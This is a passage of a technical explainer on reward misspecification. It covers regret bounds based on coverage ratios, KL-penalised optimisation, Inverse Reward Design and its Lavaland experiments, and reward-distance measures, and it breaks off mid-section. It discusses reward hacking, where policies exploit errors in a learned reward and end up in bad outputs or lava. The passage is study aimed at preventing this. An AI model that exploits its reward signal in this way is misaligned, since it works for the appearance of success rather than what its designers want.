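# Rewards Learned on One Distribution and Optimised on Another: A Common Failure in Inverse Reward Design and Preference-Based Reward Learning

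## How a reward is learned in one set of situations and used in another

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. For a board game, a programmer can write the reward down directly, such as one point for a win and none for a loss. This is harder for many other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what function of a robot's sensor readings would reward the right behaviour. Engineers therefore often estimate the reward from data about what people want, such as their choices between two outputs, and train the program on the estimate. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

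The data constrain the reward estimate only in the situations they cover. But training moves the program towards whatever behaviour the estimate scores highly, and that behaviour may fall where the data were sparse and the estimate is wrong. An error that barely shows in a test on ordinary data can then determine most of what the trained program does. This problem has several names in the literature, including reward hacking, overoptimisation and Goodhart's law.

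### Policies and the situations they produce

At each step of a reinforcement learning task, the program is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its expected return.

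For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that much of the theory then treats prompts as independent of one another. The task has a single step, so the return is the reward of the response.

Every policy produces its own mix of situations, its policy distribution $d_\pi$. In the one-step case this is the distribution of prompt and response together. In a sequential task it is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which the policy reaches each state and takes each action there:

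$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to one, and the value of the policy is then the average of $r$ under $d_\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. Evaluating a long chain of decisions therefore reduces to taking an average over a distribution that changes with the policy.

### Fitting a reward and training on it

The true reward $r$ expresses what the designer, or the people giving feedback, want. The learned reward $\hat r$ is an estimate of $r$. The procedure first fits $\hat r$ to data from some learning distribution $D$, then trains a policy to maximise the expected value of $\hat r$. The true reward affects the policy's training only through $\hat r$.

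The data are often pairwise preferences. A person looks at two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt $x$ and picks the better one, which is usually easier than writing an ideal response or giving a score out of ten. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to a reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

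Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Fitting the model means finding the $\hat r$ that maximises the total log-probability of the recorded choices, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. For language models, $\hat r$ is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

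Christiano and colleagues used this model to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and spent three to five seconds on each pair. The sum of the learned reward over a clip replaced $r(x,y)$ in the formula. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. The researchers fitted the reward while the policy trained, so the clips showed the policy's current behaviour, and they reported that continually collecting new comparisons kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe for language models instead collects the comparisons first, then trains the policy on the finished reward model.

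### A bound on regret

How much can errors in $\hat r$ cost? Let $\pi^\star$ be the policy with the highest value under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest value under the learned one. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is the true reward lost by using it instead of $\pi^\star$, that is, $J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)$. Write $\hat J$ for value under the learned reward. Adding and subtracting two terms gives

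$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. What remains is the amount by which the learned reward underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the trained one. In a one-step task, each is at most the mean absolute error under the policy concerned:

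$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{d_{\pi^\star}}|\hat r-r| + \mathbb{E}_{d_{\hat\pi}}|\hat r-r|.$$

Both averages run over the wrong distributions. Anyone who tests $\hat r$ on held-out data learns about its error under $D$, and the step from there to $d_\pi$ requires a change of measure. Let $z$ stand for a situation, meaning a state with an action or a prompt with a response. For any policy $\pi$,

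$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}|\hat r-r| = \sum_z D(z)\,\frac{d_\pi(z)}{D(z)}\,|\hat r(z)-r(z)| \;\le\; C(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_D|\hat r-r|,\qquad C(\pi)=\max_z\frac{d_\pi(z)}{D(z)}.$$

$C(\pi)$ is the coverage ratio, the largest factor by which the policy makes any situation more likely than it is under the learning distribution. Putting the pieces together,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big(C(\pi^\star)+C(\hat\pi)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_D|\hat r-r|.$$

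In a discounted task, the right-hand side has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. If a policy reaches situations that have zero probability under $D$, its coverage ratio is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

Versions of this argument appear throughout the theory of learning from fixed data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits regret in the same way but measures the error by its mean square. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) applies the change of measure to language models. It bounds the gap between a policy's value under the learned reward and its value under the true one by the root-mean-square error on the training data times a coverage coefficient. This coefficient, which the paper calls an amplification factor, is the root mean square of the ratio $d_\pi/D$.

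### One bad output in a thousand

Suppose a one-step task has a single prompt, and one bad output has probability 0.001 in the data, a true reward of −1 and a learned reward of +1. Every other output has a true and learned reward of 0. The mean absolute error on the data is then 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, which is excellent for a reward model by most standards.

The policy that maximises the learned reward gives the bad output every time. It earns −1, while any policy that avoids the bad output earns 0, so its regret is 1. Its coverage ratio is 1/0.001, or 1,000. The best policy can follow the data but leave out the bad output, so its coverage ratio is barely more than 1. The bound is therefore about 1,001 × 0.002, or 2. The mean-square version also gives about 2, the product of the coverage coefficient, $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$, and the root-mean-square error, about 0.063.

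The bound is twice the true regret because the learned reward overestimates the bad output by more than is needed to make the policy choose it. With a learned reward of +0.01 on that output, the policy would still have chosen it, but the error would have been half as large and the bound close to 1.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a more general case with the same structure. Many bad outputs share a small total probability, and each has a true reward of −1 but a positive learned reward. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to that total probability, so the learned reward looks well calibrated on ordinary samples. But optimising it hard enough still concentrates the policy on the bad outputs.

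Part of this upper bound, including its dependence on coverage, is unavoidable for algorithms that can sample responses from a base model and look up their learned rewards, but never see the true reward. For any such algorithm, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, constructed a case in which regret is at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward and $C$ measures how well the base model covers the policy used for comparison.

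That result concerns coverage of the good policy, but the damage in the worked example came entirely from the coverage ratio of the trained policy. A more cautious learner can avoid most of that damage. Lee and colleagues compare a greedy policy, which maximises the learned reward as it stands, with a pessimistic one, which first deducts an amount that grows as coverage gets worse. The guarantee for the greedy policy requires data on every action that is best under some candidate reward function, whereas the guarantee for the pessimistic policy requires good coverage of only the best policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) draws the same contrast and notes that covering one policy is usually a far weaker requirement than covering them all. In the example, with the correct outputs treated as one, the deduction is about 2 for the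 bad output and 0.002 for the good one, so the pessimistic policy picks the good one. However, Lee and colleagues point out that this approach requires knowing the size of the error and the probabilities under which the data arose, both of which may be unknown.

A learned reward can happen to be accurate far from its data, so a large coverage ratio does not prove that anything has gone wrong. In a test on questions with an answer key, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-1.7B on a judge's calibrated estimate of whether each answer was correct, and logged the actual correctness of all 25,600 samples in each run. The gap between reward and actual correctness stayed flat as the policy changed, and the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. This was a favourable setting, with one small model and a clear notion of a right answer, but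 it shows that the failure does not always occur.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually restrain the policy with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which training starts. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the expected log ratio of the two probabilities. For a fixed prompt, which the notation here leaves out, it is

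$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Training then maximises the expected learned reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence, where the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. A smaller $\lambda$ means harder optimisation of the learned reward. (Notation varies between papers: some write $\beta$ or $\tau$ for this weight, and some use $\beta$ for its inverse.)

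The problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for $\hat r$ and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into $\lambda\log Z(x)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. The best penalised policy is thus the reference policy with each output reweighted by $\exp(\hat r/\lambda)$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, spells out the limits. With a very large $\lambda$ the policy stays near the reference. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero it concentrates on the outputs with the highest learned reward among those the reference can produce, and an output with zero probability under the reference never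 appears at all.

If the reference policy is also the source of the data, the worked example behaves as follows.

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of the bad output | Coverage ratio | KL divergence | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 2.7 | 0.001 | −0.0027 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 129 | 0.51 | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 957 | 6.4 | −0.96 |
| no penalty | 1 | 1,000 | 6.9 | −1 |

Between $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$ the policy goes from nearly harmless to nearly always bad. The coverage ratio also climbs much sooner than the divergence, because the divergence averages the log ratio while the coverage ratio takes the largest ratio there is. At $\lambda=0.2$ the policy has moved only half a unit in KL divergence and yet makes the bad output 129 times as likely as before. (Here there is nothing to gain from optimisation, so the true reward only falls; in experiments with language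 models it typically rises first.)

The penalty also works the same way whether the learned reward is right or wrong, because the factor $\exp(\hat r/\lambda)$ depends only on the learned reward. A rare output that deserved its +1 would have gained probability by the same factor as the bad one, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the mistake also holds back an equally rare improvement.

Regret in the penalised problem can also be bounded in terms of coverage. Dandapanthula and colleagues count the KL penalty as part of a policy's value and prove that regret is at most $1/(2\lambda)$ times a coverage factor times the variance of the reward error under the distribution of the labelled outputs. Their coverage factor is the largest ratio along a path of policies from the trained one to the best one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the exponential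 reweighting as the form of the distribution shift, so it evaluates a fitted reward model by the true reward of the resulting policy instead of by the model's prediction error.

### Other ways for a learned reward to be wrong

Wrong labels are a separate problem. Raters make mistakes, which Christiano and colleagues modelled by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Raters also disagree. Liu and colleagues list differences in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and warn that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward. Both problems make $\hat r$ wrong on the learning distribution itself, where a second round of careful labelling can find the errors. The failure in the worked example can occur even if every label is correct, because the bad output seldom reaches a labeller. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of not containing it.

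Tang and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's measured and true performance, using separate terms for reward shift and for sampling noise, which is the scatter that comes from having finitely many data points. The sampling term shrinks as the numbers of test prompts and sampled responses grow. The reward shift term contains neither number, so further testing against the same learned reward will not reduce it. More labels from the learning distribution do help, because they lower the error that the coverage ratio multiplies, but they help slowly for rare outputs.

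Some kinds of data cannot identify the reward, no matter how much is collected. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and Zhao briefly proves that adding any prompt-dependent constant to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice between responses to one prompt, but it inflates the measured error $\mathbb{E}_D|\hat r-r|$, so Lee and colleagues subtract each prompt's average before comparing the two rewards. Gaps in coverage are more serious. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers sequential tasks in which a learner chooses what to label from a fixed pool of experience. If the pool misses a direction in feature space that the best policy uses, no strategy for choosing labels can recover it. The coverage ratio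 is then infinite, and distribution shift and lack of identification become the same problem.

### Two causes of the shift

The policy distribution can diverge from the learning distribution because the environment or the policy changes. Tang and colleagues separate these causes for language models. They show that their coverage coefficient is at most the product of two factors. The first compares the prompts in use with the prompts that people labelled, and the second compares the trained policy's responses with those of the policy that supplied the data.

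In reward design, the shift comes mainly from changes of environment. An engineer writes a reward by hand and checks it in the situations that come to mind, which form the learning distribution. The robot then operates in a different environment, for instance on terrain with lava that the designer never considered. This shift exists before any training in the new environment begins, and even a fixed policy would encounter it. A KL penalty towards a reference policy does not reduce this shift, because the distribution of prompts does not depend on the policy.

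In preference learning, the prompts may stay the same while training changes the responses. This shift starts at zero and grows with the strength of optimisation, moving the responses towards outputs that the learned reward overrates as well as towards those that are really better. Liu and colleagues argue in statistical terms that the error that matters is the one at the output optimisation selects, and that good average accuracy on the original comparisons does not guarantee a small error there. In this case, limiting how far the policy moves or collecting new labels on its current outputs does help, although Dandapanthula and colleagues note that each round of relabelling requires another batch of annotations and another training run.

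Both shifts affect a language model in public use, because its users ask things that the labelled prompts did not cover and its responses have changed since the labelling. The two mismatches multiply, so a threefold mismatch in prompts and a tenfold mismatch in responses can together magnify the reward error thirtyfold.

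## Inverse reward design and the lava its designer never considered

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a reward that stays fixed while the environment changes. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward, watches the robot on maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and adjusts the reward until the behaviour looks right. The robot then runs on maps that are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises this reward may drive through it. Lava has zero probability under the learning distribution, so the coverage ratio of any policy that crosses it is infinite.

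"Inverse Reward Design" proposes treating Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, interpreted in light of where she tested it. Her reward shows that she likes the resulting behaviour on dirt and grass. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so her reward is not evidence of what she wants when there is lava.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

A reward design problem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take from earlier work by Singh and colleagues, has four parts:

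- the true reward $r^*$;
- a world model $\tilde M$, meaning an environment with states, actions and transition probabilities but no reward;
- the set of rewards that the designer could write down;
- an agent model, which gives the probability that an agent with a given reward follows each trajectory $\xi$ through $\tilde M$.

The designer must pick a proxy reward $\tilde r$ from the set so that the agent's behaviour in $\tilde M$ earns a high true reward. This proxy corresponds to the learned reward $\hat r$, although a person wrote it by hand.

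In the inverse problem, the proxy is observed and the goal is to recover the unknown true reward $r^*$, or in practice a probability distribution over it. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour, whereas here the designer supplies a reward function.

The forward problem still appears in much the same form. *RDA* (2026) defines it as finding the reward $R$ that maximises $S(L(E,R),I)$, where $L$ trains a policy on $R$ in an environment $E$ and $S$ scores the policy's behaviour against an instruction $I$. The reward affects the score only through behaviour in $E$, so if $E has no lava, two rewards that differ only on lava get the same score.

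To make the inverse problem tractable, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that rewards are linear. A trajectory has a vector of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on each terrain, and its reward is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$ for some weights $w$. Write $w^*$ for the true weights and $\tilde w$ for the proxy's. Their central assumption is that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it leads to high true reward in the training environment:

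$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature vector of an agent that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. The number $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL penalty) describes how good the designer is. At zero she picks proxies at random, and at large values she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over true weights after seeing the proxy:

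$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int\exp(\beta\,w^\top\phi_{w'})\,dw'.$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\phi_{w'}$ is the average feature vector that would have resulted if the designer had written $w'$. The proxy affects the posterior only through $\tilde\phi$, so two proxies that lead to the same training behaviour count as the same evidence.

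### A small posterior

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over four dirt cells and the other over two grass cells. Each dirt cell is worth −1. The true weight on grass is either −3 or −1, and the true weight on lava is −10, −1 or +8. All six combinations are equally likely beforehand, Alice can write any of them as her proxy, and $\beta=1$. She writes −3 for grass and leaves lava at −1, the same as dirt.

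With this proxy the robot takes the dirt route, which is worth −4. The grass route is worth −6 if the true grass weight is −3, and −2 if it is −1. In the first case, Alice would choose a proxy that leads to the dirt route with probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6})$, or 0.88. In the second, the probability is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-2})$, or 0.12. The posterior is therefore:

| | Lava −10 | Lava −1 | Lava +8 | Total |
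|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.88 |
| Grass −1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

The probability that grass is worth −3 has risen from 50% to 88%, while each lava weight still has its prior probability of a third. The lava count is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every route that contributes to $\tilde Z(w)$, so the lava weight only ever multiplies zero. Further testing on maps without lava would sharpen the estimate for grass and leave lava where it was. (This assumes that the prior treats the weights as independent. If the prior linked them, learning about grass would also shift the estimate for lava.)

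### Approximating the normalising constant

With six proxies, the sum is easy to compute. In general, $\tilde Z(w)$ sums over every proxy the designer could have written, and each term requires solving a separate planning problem. The sum also varies with $w$, so it doesn't cancel when one compares two candidate rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first samples $N$ weight vectors, computes the training behaviour $\phi_i$ that each leads to, and replaces the integral with

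$$\hat Z(w)=\exp(\beta\,w^\top\phi_w)+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp(\beta\,w^\top\phi_i).$$

The extra term is the behaviour that results from optimising the candidate $w$ itself, and including it improved the results.

The second approximation integrates over trajectories instead of proxies, with $Z(w)=\big(\int\exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\big)^\beta$. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm computes the robot's training behaviour under the proxy, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them. A larger $\beta$ assumes a better designer and so counts as more demonstrations. Both approximations leave the lava weight at its prior, since no trajectory on the training maps contains lava.

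### Planning against the worst sampled reward

A robot with a posterior over rewards can still cross the lava. Suppose a new map offers a shortcut over two lava cells or a detour over six dirt cells. Under Alice's proxy the shortcut is worth −2 and the detour −6, so the robot takes the shortcut. The average lava weight in the posterior is (−10 − 1 + 8)/3 = −1, the same as in Alice's proxy, so a robot that maximises expected reward also takes the shortcut. With linear rewards, maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so uncertainty about the weights does not affect the plan.

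Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weight vectors $w_i$ from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose reward is highest under the worst of them. In the example, the shortcut is worth −20 in the worst case and the detour is worth −6 in every case, so the robot takes the detour. (For neural reward models, an ensemble of separately trained models can stand in for the samples.)

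Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this "totally failed" at first. It failed because behaviour, like preference data, reveals only differences in reward, so each sampled reward includes its own arbitrary constant. Each constant adds the same amount to every route, so it doesn't affect which route has the highest average reward, but it can change which has the highest minimum. Suppose one sampled reward gives the left route 3 and the right route 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. The worst-case values are 0 for left and 1 for right, so the robot goes right. Now subtract 100 from both values in the first reward. The left route still scores 2 higher under that reward, but that reward is now the worst case for both routes, so the robot goes left.

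The solution is to measure each sampled reward from a common reference point:

$$\max_\xi\,\min_i\,\big[w_i^\top\phi(\xi)-c_i\big].$$

The choice of $c_i$ determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. If every sampled reward gives the starting state a value of zero, the robot tends to stay where it is. If every sampled reward instead gives the average features from training a value of zero, the robot tries to reproduce its training behaviour. A third option compares each trajectory with all the others on the map. The second option worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps usually had a route similar to those in training. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the inference cannot supply this fallback, and that someone has to specify it.

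Taking the minimum separately at each step made an even bigger difference than the reference point. The planner can then use a different sampled reward for each cell, which is more cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it also works with a less complete set of samples, because different samples can capture the worst cases for different terrains. Judging a whole trajectory by one reward requires a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain at once.

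Suppose each sample has an independent one-in-ten chance of rating any given terrain as very bad. Among 50 samples, there is a 98% chance that each of three terrains gets at least one very bad rating, but only a 5% chance that at least one sample rates all three as very bad.

### What happened in Lavaland

The main experiment measured how often the robot entered a lava cell on the test maps. It compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used worst-case planning on each of the two approximate posteriors. There were four conditions:

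| Condition | What the robot observes | Why the proxy misjudges lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | Training never involves the lava indicator |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors with three indicators each | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain | A linear fit to dirt, grass and target gives lava an arbitrary value |
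| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers | A classifier labels lava as dirt, grass or target |

In the second condition, unlike the first, every indicator appeared in training and only the combination is new. The two sensors always agreed on the training maps, so behaviour there depends on the sum of their weights and leaves open how the reward divides between them. Some plausible rewards therefore give the ambiguous cells low values, and the worst-case planner heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

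In both of these conditions, the robot using inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than the literal robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the rates as bars without printing the values. The axis runs to 40% for these two conditions and to 80% for the other two.

For the raw observations, the researchers sampled 1,000 examples of the known terrains and fitted a linear reward to values of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The results were similar to those in the first two conditions, even though the robot had no indicator for lava.

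Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier has to give each lava cell one of three familiar labels, and on a map with many lava cells it has a fair chance of labelling at least one as the target, which draws the literal robot into the lava. Inference is also harder because the training behaviour comes from planning on the classifier's labels, which are a non-linear function of the raw observations, while the posterior covers only linear rewards on those observations. The algorithm must first find a linear reward that explains the behaviour, then work out which other rewards would explain it equally well.

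These results are weaker evidence than they may appear. A robot that never moved would score perfectly, because the measure counts only entries into lava. The researchers also chose their planner by comparing variants on the side-effects and reward-hacking tasks, so the other two conditions are the fairer test. The only baseline was the literal robot, so the experiment does not show whether a simpler rule, such as avoiding any cell unlike those in training, would have done as well. A NIPS reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) called the environments "simple toy MDPs" in a published review and asked for a real problem with a reward from a human.

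### What the inference takes for granted

The method requires information about where the designer tested the reward. A company that tunes a household robot in a warehouse full of mock living rooms knows this. It is harder to find out when the relevant environment is the one the designer had in mind, and Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that estimating that environment is central to interpreting anyone's stated goals. Suppose the robot's records wrongly include a two-cell lava shortcut on Alice's training map. Her proxy would have sent the robot across it, so the algorithm would treat the crossing as something she approved of. The posterior probability that lava is worth −10 would fall from a third to less than one in a million.

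The algorithm also needs an accurate list of the proxies the designer could have chosen. If Alice's software had offered only −3 for grass, her choice would provide no evidence about grass, but the calculation above would still give 88%. The LessWrong post *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* classifies errors of this kind, partly by whether the best option was actually available to the human.

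Linearity is a stronger restriction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a linear reward probably couldn't represent the true one well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar mismatch in simulation, inferring a linear reward when the true one was quadratic. The posterior narrowed, but regret in new environments stayed high. Worst-case planning offers little protection here because the posterior samples may all share the same error.

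The prior must also include rewards close to the true one. If −10 were missing from the list of lava weights in the example, the worst remaining value would be −1 and the cautious robot would cross the lava. Another NIPS reviewer asked where the prior should come from, but accepted that no answer would suit every case. The model also treats a designer's errors as random and independent, although people who forget lava once are likely to forget it again.

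### The price of caution

A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid other unfamiliar things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid even a giant pot of gold. Krakovna (2018), in *Deep Safety*, made the same criticism and added that disagreements between sensors might be much harder to notice in a complex environment.

If all three lava weights in the example are equally likely, caution loses more reward than it saves. The detour avoids a loss of 14 when lava is worth −10, but gives up 22 when it is worth +8. Hadfield-Menell defended the caution on AXRP by arguing that the symmetric prior is a simplification. Real failures can be catastrophic or irreversible, and worst-case planning accounts for this without requiring an estimate of how likely each disaster is. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that adding more extreme values on both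 sides of the prior would not justify the caution, because the prior has to be skewed towards bad outcomes. Hadfield-Menell agreed. The case for worst-case planning therefore depends on a belief that unfamiliar things are more likely to be very bad than very good, which the training data cannot confirm.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a different worst case. They start from the set of rewards that the feedback does not rule out, without assigning them probabilities, and choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. For planning, the loss is regret, which compares policies under the same reward, so the arbitrary constants cancel and they need no reference point.

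This rule gives a different answer in the example. Crossing the lava has a worst-case regret of 14 and the detour has one of 22, so a robot that must commit to one route crosses. If it can randomise, it crosses 61% of the time, and its worst-case regret falls to about 8.6. Lazzati and Metelli call this value the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. When it is too large, no policy can provide the desired guarantee, and the remaining options are to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

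### Asking the designer for more

Mindermann and colleagues collect more feedback by asking the designer to compare rewards. In their example, Alice is tuning an assistant that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Once she has penalised price and layovers, the assistant picks the right flight in training, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design learns only that this flight was the best available. The active version has her choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers, one leading to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight one. Her choice reveals what she thinks of overnight travel, even though she wants neither flight.

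The algorithm picks the query $Q$ with the highest expected information gain, given the earlier answers $\mathcal D$:

$$H[\tilde w\mid Q,\mathcal D]-\mathbb{E}_{r^*\mid\mathcal D}\,H[\tilde w\mid Q,r^*].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\tilde w$ is the designer's answer. The first term favours questions whose answers are hard to predict. The second removes questions whose answers are hard to predict only because the designer would find them hard to answer.

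In simulations, as few as five small queries chosen at random led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the queries actively helped further. The simulated designer made errors at exactly the rate the algorithm assumed, which a real person would not. More importantly for Lavaland, the method cannot learn the weight of a feature absent from training, as Mindermann and colleagues point out. The flight example works because the training set contained overnight flights.

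Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. They treat the rewards as independent pieces of evidence and multiply their likelihoods:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w_{1:N},\tilde M_{1:N})\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i).$$

A designer can then deal with rain in one environment and ice in another, without having to find one set of weights that works in both. Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm. On average, participants took 51.4% less time than when designing a single reward for all environments, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret on new environments. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and largely disappeared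 when each contained two or all five. The researchers showed participants the desired trajectory, so participants did not have to decide what they wanted.

In another experiment by Ratner and colleagues, people finished sooner when many different rewards produced the right behaviour in an environment, but regret on new maps was higher. This matters when choosing training environments, because success in an easy one rules out few rewards and so gives less evidence about the true one.

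Both methods plan with the average of the posterior, so neither guards against lava that appears only after deployment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines queries with worst-case planning. The robot meets its environments in batches, asks the designer about each batch, and carries the updated posterior over to the next. Worst-case planning is meant to keep the robot cautious about new features until the designer answers. A broader approach learns a reward from several types of human feedback, because each type provides only partial information. *Mavrl* (2026) is a recent example.

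In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the robot instead proposes new environments in which the current reward might fail, and the designer revises the reward before deployment. This is the most direct way to deal with the missing lava, since a single map containing lava would prompt Alice to assign it a reward. But the robot can propose such a map only if its environments can contain lava.

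## The EPIC distance and a reward that looks right on the wrong data

After collecting more feedback, a designer still has to judge whether the resulting reward is good enough to use, usually by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method (a rollout is a recorded run of a policy) and gives several reasons to want an alternative.

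Training takes a long time, and a bad result could come from either the reward or the training. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained policy goes to A, as it should, so the reward passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, a policy optimising the same reward goes to C, the worst of the three. Alice's reward passed her test on dirt and grass in the same way.

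Gleave and colleagues instead measure how far the learned reward is from the true one, without training a policy on either. This requires the true reward, so the method mainly suits benchmarks, where researchers know that reward and withhold it from the learner. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward distances for the same setting. Outside benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and placing more trust in those that agree. Agreement is weaker evidence, since rewards fitted to the same data can share mistakes.

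### What the distance has to ignore

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to measure how much they differ. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that multiplying a reward by a positive constant can change its values greatly without changing any preference between policies. A very small reward and its negative have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite order.

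Rewards can also look different because of potential shaping, which adds a term built from a function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential:

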